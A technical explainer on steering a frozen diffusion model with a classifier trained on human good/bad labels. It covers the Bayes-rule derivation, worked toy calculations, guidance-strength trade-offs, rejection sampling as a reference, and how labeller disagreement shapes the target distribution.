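# Steering a frozen diffusion sampler with classifiers trained on good/bad human labels, and how such guidance fails

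## How a diffusion model generates a sample and where it can be steered

A diffusion model generates an image, a sound or a molecular structure by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. A neural network trained on a large collection of examples computes the direction of each step. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion work this way, and so do several programs that design proteins.

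Many diffusion models produce mostly good samples but regularly produce some bad ones. Yoon, Myoung and colleagues (2023), in *Censored Sampling of Diffusion Models Using 3 Minutes of Human Feedback*, worked with a model of church photographs that put a stock-photo watermark on about 11.4% of its images. Instead of retraining the model, they trained a small classifier on images that a person had marked as good or bad, which took the person about three minutes. At every step of generation, the classifier's gradient (the direction in which its output rises fastest) nudged the sample away from watermarks. The diffusion model is called a frozen sampler because its weights stay fixed while its sampling procedure changes. The classifier is called a reward classifier, and its output r is the probability that a person would call a sample good.

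### Adding noise and learning to undo it

Training starts by spoiling good data. Take a clean sample x_0, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, and mix it with noise ε, drawn for each pixel from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

The number α_t sets the proportions. It lies close to 1 when t is small, so that x_t is nearly clean, and falls towards 0 at t = T, where x_t is practically pure noise. The squares of the two weights add up to 1, which keeps the overall spread of the values roughly constant along the way. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 noise levels. (Their symbol for this α_t is ᾱ_t.)

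This forward process involves no learning, but the network must learn to estimate the noise. Each training step picks a clean sample, a random noise level t and a fresh ε, combines them into x_t using the formula, and gives x_t and t to the network. The loss is the squared difference between ε and the network's output, ε_θ(x_t, t). Because many clean samples could have led to the same x_t, no network can recover the actual noise every time. The output with the lowest expected squared error is the mean of the noise draws compatible with x_t, weighted by their probability given x_t.

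Two useful quantities follow from that output. Solving the mixing formula for x_0 gives the denoised estimate:

x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t

The model's estimate of the clean sample is the average of the clean samples compatible with the current noisy sample, x_t. Early in generation, x_t is nearly all noise, so the average covers a huge range of possible images and looks blurry.

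The other quantity is the score, the gradient of the log density of noisy samples, written ∇ log p_t(x_t). It is an arrow attached to every possible x_t, pointing to where noisy samples of that level become more common. Up to a scaling factor it is the estimated noise with its sign reversed:

∇ log p_t(x_t) ≈ −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − α_t)

*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) derives this relation from Tweedie's formula, a classical result in statistics. Intuitively, noise has moved the sample away from the data, so the way back is in the opposite direction.

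### One reverse step, with numbers

The score matters because it is all that generation needs. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, built on a theorem from 1982 by which a noising process of this type can run backwards, with the score as the only unknown in the reversed equation. In discrete steps, a sampler starts from pure noise at t = T and repeats

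x_{t−1} = (x_t + β_t · score) / √(1 − β_t) + √β_t · z

until it reaches x_0. Here β_t measures how much noise the forward process added at step t, so that α_{t−1} = α_t / (1 − β_t), and z is a fresh draw from the normal distribution. The set of samples that come out, with their frequencies, is the base distribution.

A toy case makes the quantities visible. Suppose that every clean sample is a single number, either −1 or +1, and that both are equally common. Let α_t be 0.36, so that the mixing weights are 0.6 and 0.8, and let the current noisy value be x_t = 0.2. Only two histories could have produced it:

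- a clean +1 with noise −0.5, since 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2;
- a clean −1 with noise +1.0, since −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2.

Small draws are more common than large ones under a normal distribution, so the +1 history is more likely, with probability 0.593 against 0.407. A perfectly trained network would output the weighted average of the two noises, which is 0.111. The denoised estimate is then (0.2 − 0.8 × 0.111) / 0.6 = 0.185, and the score is −0.111 / 0.8 = −0.139. No clean sample has the value 0.185. The estimate is an average of the two possible clean values because the noisy value does not yet determine which one is correct.

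A step with β_t = 0.1 moves 0.2 to (0.2 − 0.0139) / 0.949 = 0.196 before the fresh noise is added. (This step is much coarser than those of Ho and colleagues, who let β_t rise from 0.0001 to 0.02.) If z happens to be 0.5, the noise adds 0.158, which gives 0.354. At the new level α_{t−1} is 0.4, and the same calculation puts the denoised estimate at 0.357 and the probability of +1 at 0.68. The sample has started to move towards +1, largely because of the random draw of z. Over many such steps each run settles on one value, and about half of all runs end at each.

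*Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) describes the same step another way. The sampler first estimates the clean sample, then uses that estimate and the current sample to draw a slightly less noisy one. In the toy case, the value before fresh noise is 0.099 times the estimated clean value plus 0.889 times the current value, which again comes to 0.196. A single step therefore gives the estimate little weight, and the sampler can revise it hundreds of times before the end.

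### Where a label enters

Suppose that people would call some clean samples good and others bad. For a noisy sample, let r(x_t, t) be the probability that the clean sample behind it is a good one. Bayes' rule gives the density of noisy samples that will turn out good:

p_t(x_t | good) = p_t(x_t) · r(x_t, t) / P(good)

Taking logarithms turns the product and the quotient into a sum and a difference. Taking the gradient with respect to x_t then removes P(good), the overall share of good samples, because it is the same for every x_t. What remains is

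∇ log p_t(x_t | good) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log r(x_t, t)

The first term on the right is the ordinary score, which the frozen network already supplies. The second is the guidance term, which a separate classifier can supply without anyone changing the diffusion model's weights or knowing how often the model produces good samples. If both terms were exact and the steps small, the sampler would draw from the base distribution reweighted by r, which Yoon and colleagues call the censored distribution. *Denoising Diffusion with Progressive Posterior Sampling* (2026), for example, starts from the same split to reconstruct signals from incomplete measurements.

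In the toy case, with +1 as the good value, the probability r at x_t = 0.2 is 0.593, and the gradient of its logarithm is 0.764. Adding the ordinary score gives −0.139 + 0.764 = 0.625. An independent calculation gives the same result. If the clean sample were certainly +1, the noise would have to be −0.5, and the score would be 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625.

| Quantity at x_t = 0.2 | Plain step | Steered towards +1 |
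|---|---|---|
| Estimated noise | 0.111 | −0.500 |
| Denoised estimate | 0.185 | 1.000 |
| Score | −0.139 | 0.625 |
| Next value, with z = 0.5 | 0.354 | 0.435 |

In code the change is one line. The sampler replaces the network's noise estimate with

ε_θ(x_t, t) − ω · √(1 − α_t) · ∇ log r(x_t, t)

and carries on as before. The factor ω is the guidance strength. Bayes' rule corresponds to ω = 1, and larger values exaggerate the push. The toy case is flattering in one respect, however: its r is exact. A real classifier has to learn r from labelled examples, and Lai and colleagues list among the weaknesses of the method that it needs sensible outputs on heavily corrupted inputs, where there is little left to classify.

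### From inpainting to class labels

Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) introduced diffusion models in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* and showed how to steer them. They multiplied the learned distribution by a second function, which they also called r, though they did not have a classifier in mind. If r is smooth, multiplying by it only shifts the mean of each reverse step slightly. In one demonstration, r held the known pixels of a bark photograph in place while the model filled in a missing square of 100 by 100 pixels.

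Song and colleagues trained a classifier on noised images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They used its gradient to make a single model, trained without labels, generate images of a chosen class, such as cars or horses.

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, applied the method to ImageNet, a far larger and more varied collection, and named it classifier guidance. They found that ω = 1 was too weak for a model trained without labels. The classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the requested class, corgis, but the images did not look like corgis. Raising ω brought this probability close to 100% and produced recognisable corgis. Their main measure was the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones and is better when lower. FID was 26.2 without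 guidance, rose to 33.0 at ω = 1, the strength that Bayes' rule prescribes, and fell to 12.0 at ω = 10.

The improvement came with less variety. Recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, dropped from 0.63 without guidance to 0.44 at ω = 10. Dhariwal and Nichol explain that a strength of ω amounts to raising the classifier's probability to the power ω, which concentrates samples where the classifier is most confident. A high strength is also not always best. With a model already trained on class labels, FID fell from 10.9 to 4.6 at ω = 1 but rose to 9.1 at ω = 10.

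Image generation then largely moved to classifier-free guidance, introduced by Ho and Salimans (2022) in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. This technique trains one diffusion model both with and without labels and steers by the difference between its two outputs, so it needs no separate classifier. Because it requires the labels during the generator's training, it doesn't help someone who discovers a fault in a finished model. A separate classifier remains attractive in that case. Yoon and colleagues kept Dhariwal and Nichol's formula but replaced the class label with a person's good/bad verdict.

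### Steering, fine-tuning and filtering

The two obvious alternatives to steering are fine-tuning, which changes the generator's weights, and filtering, which discards finished samples that a classifier rejects. Fine-tuning takes the most effort at the start. Yoon and colleagues cite earlier projects that needed between 1,000 and 27,000 training examples, and Lai and colleagues describe the usual route through reinforcement learning as complex and often unstable. Afterwards, each sample takes no more computation than before. The computation needed for filtering depends on how rare good samples are. With watermarks on 11.4% of images, a perfect filter would need about 1.13 draws for each image it kept; if one sample in a thousand were good, it would need a thousand. Steering needs only a small classifier in advance but adds computation to every sample, a drawback that Uehara, Zhao and colleagues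 (2025) acknowledge in *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation*. It adds the most when the classifier works on the denoised estimate, because the classifier's gradient must then pass back through the whole generator at every step. Jeon and Kim (2026), in *RadAG*, shorten that path and report 30–65% less computing time than rival methods. Steering also carries a risk that *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024) calls reward hacking, in which the classifier's score improves but the samples do not. On computation alone, filtering is hard to beat for an occasional defect, and the case for steering grows as good samples become rarer.

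## What good/bad labels ask the sampler to produce

Each human label judges one image, but the sampler needs a rule that covers every image the model could make. That rule is r(x) = P(good | x), the probability that a person would label x good. Here x is the finished, clean sample x_0, and p(x) is its density under the base distribution. A church photograph without a watermark might have r = 0.99, and one with a faint watermark might have r = 0.4, because some people would miss the watermark.

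Written out for finished samples, the censored distribution that Yoon and colleagues aim for is

p_cens(x) = p(x) · r(x) / Z

Here Z is the average of r(x) over the base distribution, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The censored distribution is what the frozen sampler would produce if a person labeled every sample and kept only those labeled "good". Bayes' rule, applied as it was to noisy samples, gives the kept samples exactly this density, with Z equal to P(good).

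Suppose 88% of base samples are sound, with r = 0.9, and 12% have a flaw, with r = 0.1. Out of 1,000 samples, people would accept 792 of the 880 sound ones and 12 of the 120 flawed ones, so flawed samples would make up 12 of the 804 accepted, or about 1.5%. A sampler that reproduced the censored distribution perfectly would still produce flawed samples at that rate, because people accept one flawed sample in ten.

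Weighting by r divides the odds of a flaw by nine here (0.9 / 0.1), whatever the odds were before, so how much it helps depends on the base model. In one experiment by Yoon and colleagues, 68.6% of generated photographs of tench, a kind of fish, contained an unwanted human face. Weighting with the same two values of r would still leave faces in 19.5% of the censored distribution.

### Soft weights and hard cut-offs

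The censored distribution removes only samples whose r is exactly 0. A hard cut-off instead discards every sample below a threshold, say r = 0.5, and leaves the relative frequencies of the others unchanged. In the example, it would remove all flawed samples.

Zhai, Kasa and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, compared the two kinds of target, with a learned preference score in place of r. They proved that soft reweighting of any finite strength leaves some probability below the threshold. They also proved that the base distribution with a cut-off is closer to the original than any other distribution with no probability below the threshold. The cut-off is therefore the better target when every sample must meet a standard.

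A threshold of 0.5, however, treats samples with r = 0.51 and r = 0.99 alike but separates 0.49 from 0.51, a difference too small to trust in a classifier trained on a few dozen labels. Raising the threshold permits fewer samples and so, under the assumptions of Zhai and colleagues, reduces diversity. A hard threshold is also difficult to use for guidance, because a step function is flat on both sides and so has zero gradient there. Zhai and colleagues use smooth penalties instead.

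### What a higher guidance strength aims for

At ω = 1 the target is the censored distribution. For larger values, Yoon and colleagues offer two readings. One is that ω is a heuristic for making the guidance stronger. The other is that the sampler attempts to draw from a strengthened target,

p_ω(x) = p(x) · r(x)^ω / Z_ω

where Z_ω is the average of r(x)^ω over the base distribution. In the example, ω = 2 divides the odds of a flaw by 81 instead of 9, and the flawed share falls to 0.17%.

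The second reading is only approximately right. By a general formula in the tutorial by Uehara and colleagues, exact guidance towards p_ω at a noisy sample x_t would average r(x_0)^ω over the clean samples compatible with x_t. The usual guidance term corresponds to averaging r(x_0) first and then raising the result to the power ω. The two gradients generally differ unless ω = 1.

The strengthened target is also the best compromise between high values of r and closeness to the base model, if the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures closeness:

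KL(q ‖ p) = the average of log( q(x) / p(x) ) over samples x drawn from q

It is 0 when q and p are the same distribution and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q puts probability on samples that p never produces. Among all distributions q, p_ω maximises

ω · (average of log r(x) over q) − KL(q ‖ p)

To see why, combine the two terms into the average of log( p(x) · r(x)^ω / q(x) ) over q. Because p(x) · r(x)^ω equals Z_ω · p_ω(x), this average is log Z_ω − KL(q ‖ p_ω). Since log Z_ω is the same for every q, and the KL divergence is never negative and is 0 only when q = p_ω, the average is largest when q = p_ω. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) reaches the same result for any reward by finding the best ratio q(x) / p(x) at each x.

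The censored distribution keeps a few flawed samples because removing them would lower this objective at ω = 1. In the example, the base distribution scores −0.369, a cut-off that removes every flawed sample scores −0.233, and the censored distribution scores −0.218. Removing the last 1.5% would raise the average of log r by 0.033 but add 0.048 to the KL divergence. A larger ω gives the first term more weight, so the distribution that maximizes the objective keeps fewer flawed samples.

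A larger ω also reduces the relative weight of some samples that nobody wanted to remove. Suppose a typical good sample has r = 0.95 and an unusual one, perhaps a church with an odd shape, has r = 0.80. People would accept either most of the time, but ω = 5 multiplies the unusual sample's weight relative to the typical one by (0.80 / 0.95)^5 = 0.42.

| Target | Flawed samples | Relative weight of the unusual sample | Share of base samples accepted by exact rejection |
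|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 12% | 100% | 100% |
| ω = 1 (censored distribution) | 1.5% | 84% | 80% |
| ω = 2 | 0.17% | 71% | 71% |
| ω = 5 | 0.0002% | 42% | 52% |
| Cut-off at r = 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 88% |

The flawed shares and acceptance rates use r = 0.9 for all sound samples. By ω = 2 only about one sample in 600 has a flaw, so raising ω further changes almost only the mix of sound samples. The table's values are for a correct r; if the classifier makes mistakes, raising ω amplifies those too.

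### Exact rejection sampling as the reference

Rejection sampling can produce the censored distribution without any guidance. It draws a sample x from the frozen sampler, accepts it with probability r(x), and otherwise discards it and draws again. The accepted samples follow p(x) · r(x) / Z exactly, and the procedure doesn't require knowing Z. For a strengthened target, the acceptance probability is r(x)^ω. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) uses rejection sampling as a building block for drawing from reweighted distributions.

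The drawback is that discarded draws waste computation. In the example, the procedure accepts about 80% of samples, so each accepted sample takes 1.24 draws on average. If 68.6% of samples were flawed, it would accept 35% and need almost three draws for each accepted sample. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, point out that strong reweighting often makes acceptance rare in practice. The waste grows faster still if a whole batch must pass or fail together, as in the problem Zhai and colleagues study. If 88% of single images pass, a batch of four passes 60% of the time and a batch of sixteen only 13%.

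Exact rejection provides a standard for guidance even where it is too slow to use. Given the same r and ω, a guided sampler should produce the same mix of samples as exact rejection. If it produces fewer flawed samples, it has missed its target, even though the result looks like an improvement, and it may have lost variety. Dandapanthula and Boffi make this kind of comparison for distributions simple enough that a formula gives the exact target.

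Yoon and colleagues also compared guidance with what they call rejection sampling, which discarded every image whose classifier score fell below a threshold of 0.5 or 0.8. At those thresholds, it accepted 28.2% and 25.5% of the tench images, and 74.5% and 55.8% of images from a bedroom model. Guidance left fewer bad images than this filter, which is evidence that it is useful in practice. But a hard cut-off doesn't target the censored distribution, so the comparison can't show whether guidance reproduces that distribution.

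Anil and colleagues prove a result that connects the two kinds of filter. For a broad class of acceptance rules in which a higher reward never lowers the chance of acceptance, the distribution of accepted samples maximises the average log acceptance probability minus a KL penalty. Accepting with probability r therefore corresponds to a reward of log r, as above, and a hard cut-off corresponds to a reward of 0 above the threshold and minus infinity below it.

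### Reweighting adds nothing new

Rejection sampling can only keep what the frozen sampler has already drawn. The censored distribution has the same limit, because p(x) · r(x) is 0 wherever p(x) is 0. Yoon and colleagues therefore propose their method for models that already produce good samples some of the time. It adds no new abilities and does not aim to improve the good images. Samples with equal r keep their relative frequencies, so among churches without a watermark, the ratio of dull images to striking ones stays the same.

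Rare samples gain little too. Since r is at most 1, no sample can become more than 1/Z_ω times as common as it was. In the example, that limit is 1.24 times at ω = 1 and 1.92 times at ω = 5, so an image that turns up once in 10,000 draws remains rare however much people like it. These limits apply to the target, but a guided sampler that only approximates the target can produce images that the base model would almost never make.

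### What a single good/bad label leaves out

The value of r measures how likely people are to accept a sample, not how good the sample is. A slight flaw that everyone notices therefore lowers r more than a serious flaw that most people overlook. Once nearly everyone accepts a sample, r is close to 1, and improving the sample further hardly changes r.

Samples that are almost right are especially hard to label consistently, because each annotator must decide how small a fault to ignore. Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this effect with six professional annotators and images from three models. They scored agreement with Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. When annotators judged the lettering in an image as correct or incorrect, α was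 0.63. A scale from 1 to 5 raised it to 0.81, and judging the text word by word raised it to 0.89. The test used only 30 prompts, and the margins of error for the first two methods overlap slightly, but the gain from judging word by word is clear.

Adding points to the rating scale does not always solve the problem. When annotators gave visual artifacts an overall score from 1 to 5, their agreement was only α = 0.39, compared with 0.82 when they marked the faulty regions with a brush. They agreed fairly well on where the faults were but not on how to sum them up in one number. A good/bad label carries even less detail than that score, and a classifier trained on it must infer which part of the image caused the verdict.

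One remedy is to ask labelers a separate question about each kind of flaw. In *Censored Sampling for Topology Design*, Kim, Park and Kim (2025) applied the method of Yoon and colleagues to a diffusion model that designs load-bearing structures. People labeled each design once for violations of the boundary conditions, such as material that fails to reach a fixed support, and once for floating material. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on each set of labels and added the two guidance terms during sampling, each with its own strength. When both strengths are 1, adding the terms amounts to multiplying the two classifiers' probabilities. The product equals the probability that a design passes both checks only if the two verdicts are independent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the constraints may interact, and that their binary labels miss gradations of quality and the user's intent.

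The value of r also doesn't show whether annotators disagree with each other. Two images can both have r = 0.5 when every annotator is unsure about the first, while half firmly accept the second and half firmly reject it. The censored distribution treats the two images identically, although steering favors one group's judgment over another's only in the second case.

Such splits occur in practice. For *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), Rastogi, Teh and colleagues collected harm ratings from 637 people on 1,000 pairs of a prompt and a generated image. Reliability between raters was only 0.24, where 1 would be full agreement. The researchers deliberately chose pairs that had split earlier raters, so ordinary images would probably cause less dispute. Some of the disagreement followed group lines, though. Women tended to give higher harm scores than men (probability 0.55), and Black raters higher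 scores than White raters (0.57). For images like these, r depends on who does the labelling. Rastogi and colleagues consider safety hard to sort into two categories, and offered raters a five-point scale, an "unsure" option and room for reasons.

Yoon and colleagues did all their labelling themselves and argued that their criteria were clear enough to make outside annotators unnecessary. For their hardest task, removing "broken" images of bedrooms, they wrote the criteria down. An image was bad if it met at least one of seven conditions:

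- the layout of the room was unclear;
- the bed was not a well-defined rectangle;
- a human's or dog's face was distorted;
- the lines of walls or ceilings were bent;
- the image fell into disconnected fragments;
- an object was unrecognisable;
- the image was so bright or dark that it hid the shapes of things.

Images could still be labelled good if they had complex patterns on bedding or wallpaper, violations of physics such as impossible reflections, or distorted text. Rules like these make labels more consistent, but they also make the labels depend on how the rules are worded. Under a literal reading, a flawless picture of a round bed is bad, while a picture of a bed hovering above the floor is good. The resulting r reflects these researchers' definition of "broken", which another team could reasonably define differently.

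Even the watermark task required a rule for what counted as bad. The Shutterstock watermark consists of a logo in the centre, a web address at the bottom and white lines that form an X, and the model reproduced these parts in every combination. Yoon and colleagues marked an image as bad if it showed the logo or the address. They ignored the white lines, which were often hard to make out, and other companies' watermarks, which were rare. A perfect classifier for this rule would accept images that had only the white lines or another company's watermark. The white lines still became less common under steering, because they often appeared with the logo or the address. Reweighting reduces whatever tends to accompany a rejected feature, even if it is harmless. For example, if watermarked churches more often stood under blue skies, the steered model would produce fewer blue skies.

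## Guidance from a classifier trained on noisy samples

People label finished samples, but the sampler needs a push at every noise level, including levels at which nobody could tell what the sample will become. A noisy sample has no label of its own. It only has some chance of turning into a sample that people would accept, and that chance is the average of r over the clean samples compatible with it:

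r_t(x_t) = E[ r(x_0) | x_t ]

Here r_t(x_t) is short for r(x_t, t), and E[ · | x_t ] averages over clean samples, weighting each by its probability given x_t. The formula holds because a person judges only the clean sample, so the added noise carries no further information about the verdict. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (Chen, Xu and Bu, 2026) uses the same identity for class labels.

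In principle, one can measure r_t without a classifier by pausing a half-finished image, finishing it many times with fresh noise, and counting how many of the results people accept. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (Khilar, 2026) ran this experiment with object classes instead of verdicts, using 320 images, 12 noise levels and 12 restarts of each image at each level, or 46,080 restarts in all. For a perfect model, the share of restarts that end in a class equals the probability of that class given the noisy image. The measured shares agreed well on average with the output of a classifier trained on noised photographs, with regression slopes between 0.96 and 1.11 (1 would be perfect agreement). Restarts take far too much computation to repeat at every step of generation, so in practice a classifier has to estimate r_t.

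### Why the guidance term is exact at ω = 1

By Bayes' rule, the noisy samples that will turn out good have density p_t(x_t) · r_t(x_t) / Z, and the score of this density is the ordinary score plus the guidance term. The censored distribution consists of the clean samples that people call good, so adding noise to its samples produces the same density. A sampler that follows this score at every noise level therefore reverses the noising of the censored distribution.

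The earlier toy case, in which clean samples are −1 or +1, shows this when people accept +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1. At x_t = 0.2 and α_t = 0.36, the clean value is +1 with probability 0.593, so r_t is 0.593 × 0.9 + 0.407 × 0.1 = 0.574. The gradient of log r_t is 0.631, and adding the ordinary score of −0.139 gives 0.492. A model trained from scratch on data in which +1 is nine times as common as −1 would have exactly this score at x_t = 0.2.

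One approximation remains even with a perfect classifier. The sampler starts from plain noise, whereas the derivation assumes it starts from the noised censored distribution. Dhariwal and Nichol treat the difference as negligible when the starting noise is strong enough. Chen and colleagues point out that with weaker starting noise, ω = 1 can fall slightly short of the target, and that a moderately higher ω can partly compensate.

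### Why training on noised copies estimates r_t

A noise-aware classifier learns to predict the label of a sample x_0 from a noisy version x_t, made by mixing in fresh noise at a randomly chosen level t. Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) describe this procedure for class labels in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, and Yoon and colleagues use it with good/bad verdicts. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is −log c for a good label and −log(1 − c) for a bad one, where c is the classifier's output.

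Among all the noisy copies that land on the same x_t, a fraction r_t come from samples that people called good. The average loss there is

−r_t · log c − (1 − r_t) · log(1 − c)

The derivative of the average loss with respect to c is zero only at c = r_t, so the loss is lowest when the classifier outputs the probability that guidance needs. At x_t = 0.2 in the toy case, an output of 0.574 has an average loss of 0.682, while a confident 0.9 has a loss of 1.041. Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) express the same fact using the KL divergence in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*. The average cross-entropy is the uncertainty of the label plus the KL divergence between the true and predicted label probabilities, and training can reduce only the divergence.

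This argument depends on having plenty of data. Kawar and colleagues object that a real dataset has only one label per image, so training pushes the classifier's output towards 0 or 1, and nothing guarantees that it matches the underlying probability. The objection is strongest when there are a few dozen labels and little noise, because a flexible network can then memorise which image each noisy copy came from. At high noise, copies of different images overlap, so memorising no longer works. Even an accurate probability does not ensure an accurate gradient, but r_t averages over many clean samples, which makes it smoother than r and gives some protection against misleading gradients.

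A classifier that reads x_t directly must be trained on noisy samples. When Yoon and colleagues fed noisy samples to a classifier trained on clean ones, guidance worked poorly.

Even a properly trained classifier can leave a model only partly corrected. Khilar used guidance to correct a model that drew too many horses and cars and too few birds and deer. The theory set the strength of the correction, so it needed no tuning. According to the guiding classifier, one round reduced the average imbalance from 0.134 to 0.093, while chance alone would produce 0.048. An independent, more accurate classifier measured a smaller drop, from 0.119 to 0.107. Khilar attributes the shortfall to the guiding classifier's errors.

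### The algorithm in two forms

Most implementations either correct the noise prediction or shift the mean of the reverse step. Correcting the noise prediction works as follows:

1. Draw x_T from the normal distribution.
2. Run the frozen network to get the noise estimate ε_θ(x_t, t).
3. Run the classifier on x_t and t, and backpropagate through it to get g = ∇ log r_t(x_t).
4. Compute the corrected noise ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) − ω · √(1 − α_t) · g.
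5. Take the sampler's usual step with ε̂ in place of ε_θ, and return to step 2 until t = 0.

This form also works with deterministic samplers such as DDIM, which add no new noise. DDIM computes a denoised estimate x̂_0 from ε̂ and then sets x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · x̂_0 + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε̂.

Shifting the mean requires a sampler that does add fresh noise:

1. Draw x_T from the normal distribution.
2. Run the frozen network to get the mean μ and variance σ² of the plain reverse step.
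3. Run the classifier on μ at noise level t − 1, and backpropagate to get g = ∇ log r_{t−1}(μ).
4. Draw x_{t−1} from a normal distribution with mean μ + ω · σ² · g and variance σ².
5. Return to step 2 until t = 0.

Dhariwal and Nichol derive the shift as follows. At ω = 1, the density of x_{t−1} should be proportional to the plain step's bell curve times r_{t−1}(x_{t−1}). Over a small step log r_{t−1} is nearly a straight line with slope g, so the exponent becomes

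−(x − μ)² / (2σ²) + (x − μ) · g = −(x − μ − σ² · g)² / (2σ²) + a constant

This is a bell curve of the same width, with its centre moved by σ² · g. Kim and colleagues use this form for their structural designs but evaluate the gradient at x_t instead of μ, which makes little difference when steps are small.

In the toy case with β_t = 0.1, the plain step moves 0.2 to 0.196 before fresh noise is added. Correcting the noise prediction moves it to 0.263 instead, and shifting the mean moves it to 0.266. In both forms of guidance, the gradient passes only through the small classifier, so each step takes little more compute than a plain one.

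### How the push fades

A classifier usually computes an unbounded number f, the logit, and squeezes it into a probability with the sigmoid function:

r_t = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

Then log r_t = −log(1 + e^(−f)), and differentiating gives

∇ log r_t = (1 − r_t) · ∇f

The factor 1 − r_t is the probability the classifier assigns to the bad label, so guidance weakens as r_t approaches 1. At r_t = 0.5 the sampler receives half the gradient of the logit, and at r_t = 0.99 it receives a hundredth.

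On the bad side the factor is close to 1, so the push depends almost entirely on the slope of the logit. If f is flat there, the push vanishes even if the classifier is sure the sample is bad. Sometimes a weak push is correct. At x_t = −2 in the toy case, the clean value is almost certainly −1. If people always accepted +1 and never accepted −1, the exact push would be 1.83. With acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.1 it is only 0.28, because the censored distribution keeps some −1 samples and nearly every clean value compatible with x_t = −2 has the same r. But a learned classifier can also be flat because it never learned which changes would repair a bad sample, and then the sampler gets no guidance where it needs it most.

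Weighting bad examples more heavily in training also strengthens the guidance. Yoon and colleagues train with a weighted cross-entropy. If each bad example counts k times as much as a good one, the optimal classifier's output has odds of r_t / (1 − r_t) divided by k. This lowers the logit by log k everywhere and leaves its slope unchanged, but the factor 1 − r_t grows because it is now computed from the classifier's lower output. Suppose that 11.4% of samples are bad and the weights make the two labels count equally. For a noisy sample with an average chance of being good, the factor rises from 0.114 to 0.5, so the guidance is more than four times as strong at the same nominal ω.

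### Why other guidance strengths miss their target

Exact guidance toward the strengthened target p(x) · r(x)^ω averages r(x_0)^ω. The usual rule instead averages r(x_0) first and raises the result, r_t, to the power ω, which generally gives a different value.

Suppose half of the possible outcomes have r = 0.9, half have r = 0.1, and ω is 2. The mean of r is 0.5, so the square of the mean is 0.25, while the mean of the squares is (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41. The ratio between these two values varies across noisy samples, because they are equal wherever all possible outcomes have the same r. A constant ratio would be harmless, since the logarithms of the two values would then have the same gradient. For ω above 1, the usual rule, which raises the mean to the power ω, undervalues noisy samples whose possible outcomes differ in r.

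The toy case shows the effect on the push at ω = 2, again with α_t = 0.36 and acceptance rates of 0.9 and 0.1:

| Noisy value x_t | Exact push for p · r² | Usual push, 2 · ∇ log r_t |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.19 | 0.57 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.043 | 0.076 |

The usual push is less than half the correct size for a sample heading for the bad value, and about 1.7 times the correct size for one that could still end at either value. Changing ω would not fix both errors, because the first needs a larger multiplier and the second a smaller one.

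Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022) dispute Dhariwal and Nichol's reading of ω as a power that sharpens the classifier's probability. In *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation*, they prove that in general, dividing by a single constant does not turn these powers back into probabilities over the labels. The divisor has to vary with the sample, and the usual guidance rule omits its gradient.

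For good/bad labels, a sharpened classifier would have the logit ω · f and give the push ω · (1 − r′) · ∇f, where r′ is its own, more confident output. At r_t = 0.9 and ω = 2, r′ is 0.988, so the push is 0.024 times the slope of the logit f. Scaled guidance, ω · (1 − r_t) · ∇f, gives 0.2 times the slope, about eight times as much. It therefore keeps pushing samples that a sharpened classifier would barely move. p · r^ω can still be the target despite the proof, because a weight on samples need not be a probability over labels.

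Chao and colleagues also found that scaling raised the average error of the guided score from 0.198 to 2.734 on two interlocking crescents of points, where the correct score can be computed. Much of that increase is expected, because the error is measured against the score for ω = 1, and scaling deliberately departs from that score. Their results on CIFAR-10 are more informative. Scaling raised precision within each class from 0.51 to 0.70, so more images resembled real members of the requested class, but overall recall fell from 0.61 to 0.49 and FID worsened from 4.10 to 12.48.

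The choice of sampler also matters when guidance is scaled. *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Bradley and Nakkiran that stochastic and deterministic samplers then produce different distributions, neither of which is the strengthened target. The result is for classifier-free guidance, but the scaled score has the same form in classifier guidance. *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance* (2026), which steers a robot controller with a classifier, uses a guidance strength above 1 and caps the push. It acknowledges that its samples therefore come from "no known distribution".

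### Guiding only some of the steps

Generation starts from pure noise, which is equally compatible with every clean sample, so r_T has the same value everywhere and its gradient is zero. At slightly lower noise levels the gradient is still small. In the toy case, the exact push at x_t = 0.2 is 0.08 when α_t is 0.01, compared with 0.63 when α_t is 0.36.

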